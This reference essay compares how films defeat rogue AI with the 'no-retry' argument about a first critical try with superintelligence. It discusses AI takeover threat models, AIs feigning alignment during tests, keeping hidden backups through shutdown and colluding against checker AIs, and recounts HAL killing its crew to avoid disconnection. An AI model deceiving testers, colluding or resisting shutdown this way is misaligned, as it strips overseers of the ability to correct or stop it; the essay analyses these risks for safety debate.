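# How heroes defeat rogue AI in fiction, and the argument that reality allows no second try

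## The usual ending and what it requires

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter and kills all but one of the crew. The survivor, Dave Bowman, climbs into HAL's memory compartment and pulls out the modules one at a time until the machine stops. Stories about artificial intelligence have gone back to that kind of ending ever since. In Fierce Network's *Where is your AI off switch now?*, communications analyst Stephen Saunders describes the usual arc, in which the machines rise, people resist, and through resourcefulness or luck they regain control.

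A *shutdown victory* is an ending in which people defeat a hostile AI by cutting its power, by infecting or trapping its software, or by destroying it in a fight. Bowman's disconnection of HAL is the classic case of cutting power, or close to it. In *Transcendence* (2014), a virus brings down a scientist's uploaded mind, and in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), the heroes trap a rogue program in a storage device. The superheroes in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) smash a robot with many bodies, and in Netflix's *Atlas* (2024), an analyst played by Jennifer Lopez pilots an armoured suit to defeat a renegade android. The film scholar Paula Murphy, in RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue* (2024), calls the AI takeover in *Atlas* "the most familiar trope in AI film".

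Outside fiction, people who worry about stopping an AI tend to speak of a *kill switch*, meaning any technical or legal way of stopping a system quickly. It is rarely a single physical switch, although it very often is on screen.

### Why writers end the story this way

Some of the explanation lies in how Hollywood makes action films in general. In *Anatomy of the Action Picture* (2007), the film scholar David Bordwell analyzes *Mission: Impossible III*, a spy film with no AI in it, to show how tightly Hollywood structures even a noisy action film. He finds that the hero and the antagonist both have goals, and that early scenes introduce the objects and skills that will matter later. The climax takes place under a deadline, and an epilogue then gives the audience what he calls "an emphatic resolution". The villain is an arms dealer, and the hero kills him in a fight while an explosive capsule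 in the hero's skull is minutes from going off.

A writer who replaces the arms dealer with a computer still has to give the hero a choice to make and something to do in the last twenty minutes. The machine therefore needs a location that a person can reach and a part that a person can break. It has to be an opponent that can lose, and someone has to be alive at the end.

Studios seem to prefer an enemy with a body. In the Motion Picture Association's interview *“M3GAN 2.0” Writer/Director Gerard Johnstone on Killer Tech*, Johnstone recalled that the studio worried because the killer doll has no body until halfway through the 2025 sequel. Jason Boyd, a science fiction author, argues more generally in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* that when the heroes destroy the robot, blow up the facility or upload the virus, the ending lets the audience believe that "the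 system can still be located".

Christopher McQuarrie, who directs the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, has given a different reason. In SlashFilm's *Christopher McQuarrie Likens Mission: Impossible 7 – Dead Reckoning's AI Bad Guy To The Cold War* (2023), he says he sensed public anxiety about technology and wanted to give viewers "a release". His model was *Top Gun*, which he thought people enjoyed in 1986 because it reassured them that the Cold War would turn out all right and showed them "a way out". McQuarrie was promoting his own film at the time, and his remark is evidence of what a filmmaker intends but doesn't show what audiences take from the film.

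The same pressures keep some endings out of films. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Such a film would not be much fun to watch. Bostrom suspected a "good-story bias": if people judge what is realistic by fiction, they will overrate the dangers that make good plots and dismiss the dull ones as far-fetched. He offered no experimental evidence for this supposition about psychology.

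Writers would have reason to end films with the AI being shut down whether or not people could stop a real one, so the ending's popularity is poor evidence for or against that possibility. Judging a particular victory requires looking at what the writer set up beforehand.

### Four conditions

For that purpose, this reference uses its own test with four conditions, which is not taken from film theory or the safety literature.

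1. People notice in time. In *The Matrix* (1999) most people live inside a simulation and have no idea that machines won a war against them, so it never occurs to them to look for a switch.
2. They can reach something whose loss stops the machine. Near the end of *Terminator 3* (2003) the hero gets to a bunker where he expects to find the core of Skynet, a military AI, and learns that it has none and runs as software on computers everywhere.
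3. The machine cannot prevent them. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) the computer controls the American nuclear arsenal, and it can fire missiles when its makers disobey.
4. A failed attempt leaves them able to try again. The heroine of *Atlas* has to kill the android Casca twice, and she is still there to do it the second time.

If the first three hold, an attempt has a good chance. The third is harder to meet than it looks, because an AI that is off cannot pursue its goal. Almost any AI with a goal therefore has a reason to resist being turned off, called the *shutdown incentive* below.

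The fourth condition is that the villain can't win outright when the hero's attempt fails. Viewers rarely think about this because the decisive attempt usually succeeds, but Hollywood plots depend heavily on it. In Bordwell's breakdown of *Mission: Impossible III*, the hero fails to save a kidnapped agent in the first part, captures the villain in the second and loses him again in the third before finally winning. If the villain could win outright at the first setback, the film would last only half an hour.

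Machines get second tries as well. Murphy calls it an "unfinal death" when people appear to kill an AI and it later comes back. Even HAL returns in the sequel *2010: The Year We Make Contact*.

One kind of case fits the four conditions only awkwardly. In the Fierce Network piece, Saunders imagines an AI so embedded in the electricity grid, the telephone networks and the data centres that shutting it down would mean shutting down everything that depends on it. People know where the switch is and the machine does nothing to stop them, but they do not dare to use it. On a strict reading the third condition holds, though it would be odd to say that people are in control.

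### Terms from the safety debate

Researchers call an AI *misaligned* if it pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. The word does not imply hatred. In *WarGames* (1983), a Pentagon computer nearly starts a nuclear war because it is playing a game and nobody has told it that the stakes are real. Boyd considers the idea that catastrophe does not require malice one of the genre's better ones.

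A *decisive strategic advantage* is enough power to disempower everyone else if the holder tries. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, describes it for AI as roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. An AI might have this power and never use it. But once an AI has it, Carlsmith writes, people's survival depends on how the AI makes its choices, because limits on its abilities no longer protect them. He adds that no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans.

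HAL commands only one ship, and Earth carries on however the fight with Bowman ends. The threat from film computers later grew, and KQED, the Californian broadcaster, dates the change to within a couple of years of Kubrick's film, when the machine in *Colossus* set out to take over the world.

A *survivable failure* leaves people able to understand what went wrong, repair it and try again. Most engineering failures are survivable, and many AI failures could be too. Carlsmith gives the example of catching AIs trying to take over and learning from it.

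The *no-retry argument* says that if people build an AI able to overpower humanity and it proves badly misaligned, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. So such a system has to behave well the first time people depend on it, and every earlier experiment will have been on AIs too weak to pose the same danger. The argument's best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who restated it in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*.

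That first time is the *critical try*, a phrase based on the "first critical try" in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's earlier list of reasons to expect disaster. The argument is disputed. Carlsmith, for example, accepts that such a moment may come, but thinks people should work to keep any single AI from ever holding that much power.

An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, succeed if it tried to take over, so at least one of the first three of the four conditions must fail. People would notice too late, find nothing to break, or be unable to get to it. According to the no-retry argument, the fourth condition then fails too. The film *Colossus* comes close to this. *Atlas* does not, because there is still an army to send after the culprit even though the machine uprising kills three million people.

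### How often films end this way

Boyd sorted 157 films by outcome and labelled 81 of them "Threat Averted", 56 "No Doom" and 20 "Full Doom". "No Doom" includes films such as *Her* and *Blade Runner*, where AI causes no catastrophe for humanity. In the other 101 films, people avert the threat in 81, or about four in five.

Boyd's figures call for caution because he assigned the labels himself, from short definitions, in an undated article. His table has 157 films, but his text also mentions 61, and the table has no row for "Threat Ongoing", another category he defines. "Averted" also covers more than shutdown victories. It includes films like *WarGames*, where the missiles do not launch but nobody manages to switch the computer off. The 81 is better read as a rough upper limit on the number of shutdown victories in his list.

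Labels of this kind also depend a good deal on who applies them, and two writers can fairly disagree about the same film. Boyd treats the threat in the first *Terminator* (1984) as averted, "sort of", since the heroine survives the killer that the machines sent after her. Staniforth (2026) includes the film in *5 Great Movies Where An Evil AI Successfully Destroys The World*, because the nuclear war still lies ahead.

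Larger or more formal surveys have mostly examined the role the AI plays. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a model trained to analyze more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries. The model classified the AI as a villain about half the time, a share that has held steady for seventy years. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) identifies four representations of AI in 113 films from IMDb, based on whether the AI is an individual or a system and whether it works for or against humanity.

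The full set of AI films is unclear. Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, mentions that a 2020 IMDb search for "artificial intelligence" gave 735 results, several times as many titles as Boyd or Peiro and colleagues looked at. Four in five is probably the best available figure for how often people come through once a film's AI turns dangerous, but it could easily be off by a fair margin.

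The works in the following sections cannot improve on it, because they are not a statistical sample. They run from *2001* and *Colossus* through *The Terminator* and the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* to the latest *Mission: Impossible*, and each is included because it shows people winning or losing in a different way.

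## The argument that humanity gets only one try

### Turing, Good and Bostrom

Alan Turing discussed switching off thinking machines in 1951, seventeen years before Kubrick's film. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for the BBC's Third Programme, he asked where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than people do. He said people might keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but as a species they would still "feel greatly humbled". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, connects the remark with HAL.

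Turing allowed that the switch might work, but he was bothered by the humiliation, which he compared with the prospect of the pig or the rat overtaking humankind. He was less reassuring in another text from the same year. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes him as writing that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

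I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described in 1965 how that might happen. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As Gizmodo notes, people who quote the passage often leave out the proviso. The proviso is circular, because Good expected people to learn from the machine how to control it, so it would have to be docile before they knew how to keep it that way.

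In 2002, Bostrom extended the point to all existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. People handle most risks by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and doing better next time. He argued that they can't rely on this with existential risks, because the first full-scale error would leave no chance to correct it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he added the idea of a "treacherous turn". A misaligned AI might cooperate and keep a spotless record while it is weak, since people would otherwise shut it down, then turn on them once it is strong enough to win.

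### Four steps

*AGI Ruin*, by Yudkowsky, is about *alignment*, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He would settle for a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not think alignment is impossible. If people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything, he writes, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. In his view, most of the danger comes from not having those retries.

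Developers train an AI by scoring what it does and adjusting it. Yudkowsky argues that they can't do this with a system able to kill everyone, because a bad enough output would kill them before they could correct it. They therefore have to learn about alignment from experiments on systems too weak to be lethal. Stopping at those systems won't save anyone either, he argues, because somebody else will build a more powerful one. He guessed in 2022 that two years after one developer gained the power to destroy the world, five more would have it.

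The second step is that the dangerous system will differ from the ones people tested. It will have options that never came up before, and some faults may appear only then. Yudkowsky offers a rough way to estimate how many. If pretending to be aligned is an average fault in terms of how early it appears as AIs become more capable, then about half of all faults would first appear later, in systems already capable of pretending. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he compares the problem to lending someone ten dollars, which doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

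Third, a capable misaligned AI would have a strong reason to behave well while people could still stop it. This shutdown incentive makes AI unlike almost anything else engineers test. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explains the difference in a comment on the essay. He notes that engineers can test a rocket with a dummy in place of an astronaut because the rocket works the same way with either. He compares AI to a space capsule whose software contains a variable that must be 1 in every test and 0 whenever people are aboard. Much of the other code depends on that variable, and nobody can read the code, so engineers could learn little from tests about how the capsule would work with people aboard.

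Finally, failure removes the people who would have learned from it. Most fields have cynical veterans who started out optimistic, got things badly wrong and now warn beginners. Yudkowsky points out that a field never gets such veterans if its first major failure kills everyone.

Once somebody has built an AI able to kill everyone, the first and last steps of the argument are hard to dispute. Most of the serious disagreement is about the middle two steps, which are predictions about how much such an AI would differ from earlier AIs and how well it would hide its aims.

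Yudkowsky uses "one try" to describe the whole project. A founder can redesign a shoe many times but gets only one try at the shoe company, because the money eventually runs out. Yudkowsky complains that his critics keep responding to claims he does not make: that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond humans at nearly every mental task, would win instantly, that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing, or that people should work out a safe design from pure theory.

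### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had expected that something would need fixing, so they had built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have undone the mistake.

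Viking's radio link let engineers repair many faults from a distance, but Yudkowsky's lesson is that it never made Viking as fixable as a car they could walk over to. If the link itself failed, they could do no more than if it had never existed. A kill switch has the same weakness. It helps with every failure except those that disable the switch, and a misaligned AI, unlike a careless battery update, might disable it on purpose.

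Yudkowsky uses the Mars Observer as an example of failure under new conditions. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidizer vapour had leaked through a valve, built up in the pipes over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the physics, had experience from earlier probes, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no chamber on Earth reproduced eleven months in space. Yudkowsky argues that people understand the inside of a modern AI far less well than NASA understood a valve, so they should expect worse surprises.

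His last example is France's defeat in 1940. Starting in 1929, France had built the Maginot Line, a very expensive chain of forts along most of its borders, based on what it had learned in the First World War. The planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which they thought would take an invader at least three days to cross, and probably a week. The German army came through faster than they expected. France could lose some of the many separate engagements without losing the war, but it had only one attempt at the war as a whole.

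One reader of the essay objected to the history, pointing out that the French built the line partly to push a German attack towards Belgium, where their field army could meet it, and that the deciding battle mostly took place there. The field army then lost. The correction doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's main point and perhaps strengthens it, since a project can fail even when a safeguard works as intended.

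A commenter called Steve raised a more damaging problem, which is that Germany also had only one try and won. Having only one try makes failure worse, but it doesn't show how likely failure is. Steve argued that to judge the likelihood, people need to know how hard the task is and how far the real thing differs from the tests.

The examples don't show how high that likelihood is, because Yudkowsky picked them for having gone wrong. Viking 1 was also the first American craft to land on Mars, and it landed safely. Carlsmith mentions the Moon landing as a complex job that people got right the first time, by practising in settings that were less dangerous but similar enough. A former aerospace engineer came closer to giving a failure rate, commenting that until about 2009 roughly half of all cubesats, small satellites that universities often built from off-the-shelf parts, never made contact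 after launch or failed within days. The engineer's informed guess was that a clever, well-funded but naive team would have about a 0.3% chance of landing a probe on another world.

France eventually regained its independence because other countries were still fighting Germany. If all of humanity lost to an AI, there would be nobody else to come to its aid.

### An illustrative calculation

How much harm a failure does is separate from how likely it is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that every new AI system has a 20% chance of going badly wrong. If people survive the failures, they can repair the system and try again, and they need a little over six attempts on average to get five systems to work (5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25).

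If any failure is fatal, all five systems have to work the first time. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though the engineers are just as competent and each system is just as reliable as before.

This assumes that the failures are independent. If one alignment method either works for all five or fails for all five, the chance of survival stays at 80%. Kokotajlo makes a similar calculation in his comment. He thinks people would have about a two-in-three chance of surviving one critical try if the only other handicap were the usual over-optimism. With two independent tries at those odds, failure is already more likely than not. He expects several tries, because each generation of AIs would help to build the next.

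Practising on weaker systems can reduce the risk of failure on a harder one, depending on how well the lessons transfer. For example, a harder system might have a 40% chance of fatal failure if people haven't first practised on three weaker ones. If the lessons transfer fully and each rehearsal halves the failure rate, it drops to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. If only half the benefit transfers, each rehearsal cuts the rate by a quarter, leaving it at about 17%. If nothing transfers, the rate stays at 40%.

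| How much transfers from each rehearsal | Failure rate after three rehearsals | Chance of surviving one such system | Chance of surviving five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5% | 95% | 77% |
| Half of it | 17% | 83% | 40% |
| None of it | 40% | 60% | 8% |

The figures in the last column are again based on the assumption that the systems are independent, and also that people learn nothing further along the way. Even with full transfer, five systems in a row, each fatal if it fails, leave nearly a one-in-four chance of disaster.

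Developers could easily be in the bottom row and believe they were in the top one. If the weaker systems behaved well only because they had nothing to gain by misbehaving, all three rehearsals would look like successes. Rehearsals can also teach the wrong lessons. Yudkowsky thinks some of what the French generals learned in the previous war left them worse off, and rehearsals that misled developers in the same way would push the failure rate above 40%.

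### How much do weaker systems teach?

Some of Yudkowsky's best-known critics accept that there will be a critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) agrees that powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky slides from this into claiming that people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand, which Christiano rejects.

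Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error. They can build toy versions of alignment failures and study deception before any AI is good at it. He also doubts that anyone will have to leap from a weak system to a vastly stronger one, because developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually rises. In the table's terms, there would be many rehearsals, each closely resembling the next. But he worries that nothing forces companies to do this work. They can build profitable products without solving alignment, so the failures that normally push engineers to fix things may come too late.

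Christiano also argues that an AI is unlikely to lie in wait, because training favours systems that do impressive things, and an AI that concealed its abilities would tend to lose out to one that showed them. Before anyone has an AI able to build molecular machinery, people should have seen another AI do something only slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could hide its strength for long, but a much weaker reason to think that people would know its goals. Christiano accepts that, past some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all behave well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. He also says that his list of disagreements is mostly stated without argument, so it is better read as an experienced researcher's judgement than as proof.

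Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, made a similar complaint in 2022 and restated it under *Irretrievability* in 2026. At each level of AI capability, he writes, there is some probability of a catastrophe that people can't recover from. That probability depends heavily on what they did beforehand with weaker AIs: research on alignment and control, making the world harder to attack, and getting useful safety work out of the AIs themselves. How much this helps depends on how long the weaker systems are around, how well people use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. This repeats at each level until there is a catastrophe or people can safely hand the problem over to trustworthy AIs.

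Marks thinks Yudkowsky is good at listing ways such preparation could fail but rarely engages with the best reasons to expect it to work. Marks and Christiano hope to learn partly from survivable failures, such as the AI escape of July 2026.

In much of the thread under the essay, commenters argue about whether the critics had misread Yudkowsky. One of his defenders said the question had always been whether people would learn enough, not whether they would learn anything. If Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, Bob doesn't answer her by saying that selling paintings brings in money.

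That seems right, but it supports the critics' case as much as Yudkowsky's. Ryan, one of the commenters, concluded that the two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to the dangerous one. Ryan found nothing in the essay that could settle this for AI, and Marks agreed.

Yudkowsky relies mostly on a comparison to address whether safety lessons from harmless AIs would transfer to a superintelligence with real power. He argues that the jump between the two must be far bigger than the jump from NASA's test chambers to space, and he calls the opposite view incredibly stupid. He may well be right about the size of the jump. But a system can differ enormously from its predecessors in ways that don't affect its safety, and a comparison with spacecraft can't show which differences matter. His critics have given reasons to expect some transfer, but they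 haven't shown that it would hold for an AI that knows when it is being tested.

### Gradual change

If AIs improve slowly, humanity may not face a single sudden jump in AI capability that it must survive. The AI company Mechanize argues this in an essay that S.K. reposted with critical comments on the forum LessWrong. The essay criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence is the gap between "before," when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after," when it must never try because it would succeed.

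Mechanize questions whether the line will be so sharp. It argues that Microsoft is already somewhere in the middle, since nobody can simply switch it off and it can't take over the world. Mechanize says AIs will pass through the same middle ground, where they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that people will be able to watch for problems and correct them. It adds that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through ordinary trial and error.

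Kraus (2025) makes the same point more cautiously in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones too powerful to stop. Without such a break, each generation of AIs could keep helping to make the next one safe.

Yudkowsky replies that disasters can be gradual. The German army crossed the French border one battalion after another, but France had no time to study the first battalion and rebuild its forts before the next one arrived. The Mars Observer also travelled smoothly through every mile between Earth and the place where it failed. He and Soares also tell a story about people who raise dragons as slaves. In their story, it hardly matters how fast the dragons grow, because one day they will be big enough to act together and roast their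 owners. Mechanize replies that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how the speed of their growth would affect anything.

The retort is fair, but the story also contains a serious point that doesn't depend on dragons. Whether an AI's attempt to take over would succeed can change quite suddenly, even if its abilities improve steadily. S.K. argues that no current model could take over or survive without people, so none would gain by trying. So although people rarely catch current models plotting, S.K. considers this weak evidence about what stronger ones would do. Steve compares this to the old fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size, would not make the full-sized one any safer.

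Gradual progress gives people more time and more chances to practice. It also makes it more likely that some misaligned AI will act too early and get caught, since AIs of intermediate ability may misjudge their chances of success. Mechanize has good grounds for these claims, but it has not shown that the AIs people catch would be much like the ones that wait.

Kraus also doubts that the rest of the world would fail to react to advancing AI. In the book's story, an AI named Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but its makers do no real safety testing. When Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds this implausible because job losses, deepfake scams and other visible disruptions could well alarm the public and lead to regulation first. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alarm may rise, but they think humanity "isn't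 great at responding to shocks". Kraus says that claim would need a book of its own.

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that AIs could do much of the alignment research themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to find a working method would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Christiano disagrees with both claims. He expects AIs to speed up alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous, and he thinks that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

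A reader who largely agreed with *Irretrievability* was disappointed that it didn't discuss this plan. In the comments, Yudkowsky conceded that, beyond some threshold, a superintelligence could easily align its successor. He doubted that a data centre full of AIs as clever as human geniuses would reach that threshold. But if those AIs could keep the world stable, and were wise enough to notice that they couldn't align the next system, he would count that as a victory. People would still have to get the critical try right, but it would come when they hand the work over, probably with a system much closer to the ones they have tested.

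### Does there have to be a critical try?

A commenter named Matthew asked whether "one shot" means anything more than "this could cause extinction". Extinction is irreversible whatever causes it, so the label seems to fit every such threat. The most useful reply distinguished a critical try from a deadline. If an asteroid is approaching, people may have time to send a second mission if the first misses. The deadline limits them, but a failed mission doesn't stop them from launching another. With a misaligned superintelligence, the attempt itself can end all further attempts, because the AI people have launched can stop them from trying again.

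Carlsmith adds that a critical try needn't be frightening. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water makes one, because the water could in theory be poisoned and the drinker would learn nothing from the mistake. People drink anyway because the chance of poison is tiny. He also warns that people may not know when a critical try is happening, and that more may follow the first.

Carlsmith thinks that whether humanity must face a try it cannot repeat depends on who could hold a decisive strategic advantage. The simplest case is a single AI that could take over without help from any other AI. He calls this a *unilateral* advantage, and it is the kind he hopes people can prevent by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system.

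Using other powerful AIs is the obvious way to restrain a very powerful AI, but it may only shift the problem. Other AIs might, for instance, defend computer networks against an AI hacker or supervise an AI assistant whose work no human can follow. If agents B, C and D are all that hold agent A back, the four together may be able to do what none could alone. Carlsmith calls this a *coordination* advantage. People could try to prevent it by denying AIs private ways of communicating, or by relying more on ordinary software and human guards. He still thinks some group of AIs will probably gain such an advantage if development continues unabated.

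AIs could also disempower humanity without working together, if enough of them sought power separately. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of *correlation* advantage by how much time the AIs would have. Suppose one AI escapes and copies itself across computers in one country, and a second does the same elsewhere. People may have recovered from the first escape if the second comes six months later, but they may not have if it comes within days. A war, a natural disaster or the sight of one AI trying to take power could tempt many AIs to try at once. People would find the short version harder to rule out than the long one, because they would have less time to notice and respond.

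Kraus is more hopeful because, by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of capable AI agents as well as billions of people, and many of them would not want any single agent to take over. Imperfect alignment might be enough to keep most of those AI agents from colluding.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea of playing AIs off against each other, partly because he expects superintelligences to bargain with one another and leave people out. In an example from *AGI Ruin*, an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks designs from an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer can promise the checker half the universe for letting a dangerous design through, and both then get more than they would by staying loyal to humans. The bargain works only if the checker can verify the promise, which Yudkowsky says is beyond AIs of human intelligence. By his account, then, playing AIs off against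 each other might work until they are smart enough to verify such promises.

His other objection is that the scheme has to work the first time. If people rely on several AIs to restrain each other and the arrangement collapses, everyone dies and nobody is left to try another. He says that wings do not repeal gravity, which is true, but aircraft still fly. A plan that gets only one try and might fail fatally is still worth having if it makes a fatal failure less likely.

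Kokotajlo, in a more practical comment, argues that a critical try is dangerous because it is both critical and in important ways a first, and that people can work on either part. They can make it less of a first by running realistic tests that the AI can't recognize as tests. They can make it less critical with monitoring, layers of backup, or even paying AIs to cooperate, so that people can recover from one failure. He doubts that companies in a race will spend the time. He puts the chance that their present plans fail at 80% or 90%, though he admits he has no good way to calculate it. His overall estimate of catastrophe is lower because governments might step in.

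### Whether the AI gets only one try as well

Another commenter asked whether an AI's first attempt to take over the world should also fail, if first attempts at hard things usually do. The AI would have no experience, the commenter reasoned, and human society is complicated and often irrational. Someone replied that the contest would be like a single game of chess between an adult and a baby, in which having only one game would not be a problem for the adult.

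This argument holds for an AI that is vastly superior to people. But the commenter who raised the question pointed out that the first AI to make an attempt may not be that capable. In that case, people might well notice in time and stop it, and the AI could fail the way film villains do.

Even so, the two sides don't face the same risks. An AI whose plan fails can try something different if nobody notices the failure or if it has already copied itself elsewhere. People could also lose without the AI winning, for instance if it released a lethal virus and then couldn't keep itself running.

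The same commenter worried about how people would interpret the early failures. The first attempts might be so clumsy that companies hush them up, or treat them as a computer security problem and improve their defences without fixing the AIs' goals. A run of easy victories could then convince people that misaligned AIs can't do much harm, while later AIs learned from the failed attempts how to do better.

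## HAL 9000 in 2001: A Space Odyssey, switched off by hand

HAL 9000 is a good example of a machine that attacks too early. It kills four of the five men aboard its ship, but the fifth switches it off by hand.

Dave Bowman and Frank Poole are awake aboard the ship, Discovery, while three scientists hibernate. Only HAL knows the mission's purpose, which is to follow a radio signal that an alien object on the Moon has sent towards Jupiter.

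### A fault that nobody can find

The trouble starts when HAL reports that a unit in the antenna, the ship's link to Earth, will fail within 72 hours. Bowman goes out in a pod, a one-man craft with mechanical arms, and swaps the unit for a spare. He tests the old one and finds nothing wrong. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail so they can trace the cause. Mission Control reports that an identical computer on Earth, working from the same data, has concluded that HAL made a mistake. HAL answers that such discrepancies have always been due to human error.

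Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to talk in private. They order HAL to rotate it, and when nothing happens they conclude that HAL can't hear them. They agree to put the original unit back, as HAL proposed. If it doesn't fail, they will disconnect HAL's higher functions, leave the automatic systems running and carry on under the control of a computer on Earth. Bowman says that nobody has ever disconnected a 9000, and adds, "I'm not so sure what he'd think about it".

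Bowman and Poole were right that HAL couldn't hear them, but they had tested only its hearing. HAL could see them through the pod's window, and it read their lips.

When Poole goes outside to put the unit back, HAL takes control of his pod and attacks him with it, cutting his air line and sending him tumbling into space. Bowman takes another pod to fetch him and leaves his helmet behind. While he is away, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping men. Bowman comes back with Poole's body, and HAL refuses to open the doors. In the exchange, which the University of Illinois has posted online, HAL says, "I know that you and Frank were planning to disconnect me", and adds that the mission is too important to let Bowman jeopardize it.

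Bowman lets go of the body and opens the emergency airlock with the pod's arms. He then blows off the pod's door, so the escaping air throws him across the gap into the ship. He goes to HAL's processor and removes the memory modules while HAL pleads with him, loses its faculties and finally sings "Daisy Bell". TCM's *2001* synopsis calls the procedure a "mechanical lobotomy".

Until the talk in the pod, HAL has hurt nobody, and its only known fault is a doubtful prediction that an antenna part will fail. It starts killing after it learns of the plan to switch it off, and it gives that plan as its reason. The two astronauts plan to disconnect HAL only if the part doesn't fail on schedule, but HAL doesn't wait to find out. Filmsite's synopsis, *2001*, leaves open whether the fault report was an honest mistake or part of a conspiracy against the crew. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside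 the film, Earth orders the disconnection and HAL interrupts the message by faking an antenna failure.

The astronauts probably made their worst mistake when Poole went outside in a pod that HAL could steer, just after they had agreed that they might have to disconnect HAL.

Audiences in 1968 had seen murderous robots before, but according to Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023), those robots generally followed someone else's orders, and a computer that calmly refused an order was a shock.

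### What Bowman's victory depended on

The crew only partly meets the first of the four conditions, noticing in time. They could check HAL's prediction about a part within three days, Bowman could carry the part indoors, and a second computer had the same data, so they knew that something was wrong. But they took it for a malfunction, and neither man expected HAL to kill anyone.

Finding something to break is easier, because HAL's mind sits in one room and has no copy elsewhere on the ship. Conveniently, Bowman can also remove HAL's reasoning modules without shutting off the air supply. If the same modules had handled both reasoning and air, he would have faced the problem Saunders imagined with an AI embedded in the electricity grid.

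HAL nearly prevents Bowman's attempt to switch it off. It controls the pod doors and the life support, and it knows about the emergency airlock. When Bowman says he will use the airlock, HAL replies that he will find this "rather difficult" without his helmet, and it seems to assume that the difficulty will be enough to stop him. In the novel, HAL is more thorough and lets the air out of the whole ship, and Bowman survives only because he reaches a shelter with its own oxygen and a spare suit.

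Bowman has one chance, because if he misjudges the jump, nobody is left aboard to make another. But Earth can send more people, as it does in the sequel.

An AI running on servers in many places could not be switched off from a single room, as HAL is, and it could keep copies of itself. Pulling out modules by hand would stop only one machine among many. A note in *Problem of fully updated deference*, a MIRI article on Arbital, raises the worse possibility that the AI could keep a hidden backup while people shut down the original hardware. The shutdown would appear to have worked, so they would have no reason to try again.

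The visible error and the usable airlock come from HAL's limited ability. A clumsy AI on a network could make equally obvious mistakes. A more capable one would be less likely to volunteer a prediction that its operators could check within days. It might still overlook a door, but that door would probably let people into only one building.

### Resisting without fear

As Bowman pulls out the modules, HAL tells him that it is afraid. Shmoop's *2001* study guide asks whether the fear is genuine or a trick to make him stop. The film doesn't settle this, but the killings can be explained without an answer, because HAL had already cited the mission when it refused to let Bowman in through the airlock.

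*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that even a robot indifferent between life and death has an incentive to avoid being switched off. The paper disputes the view that an AI would resist shutdown only if somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. It quotes Stuart Russell, one of its four authors, as saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

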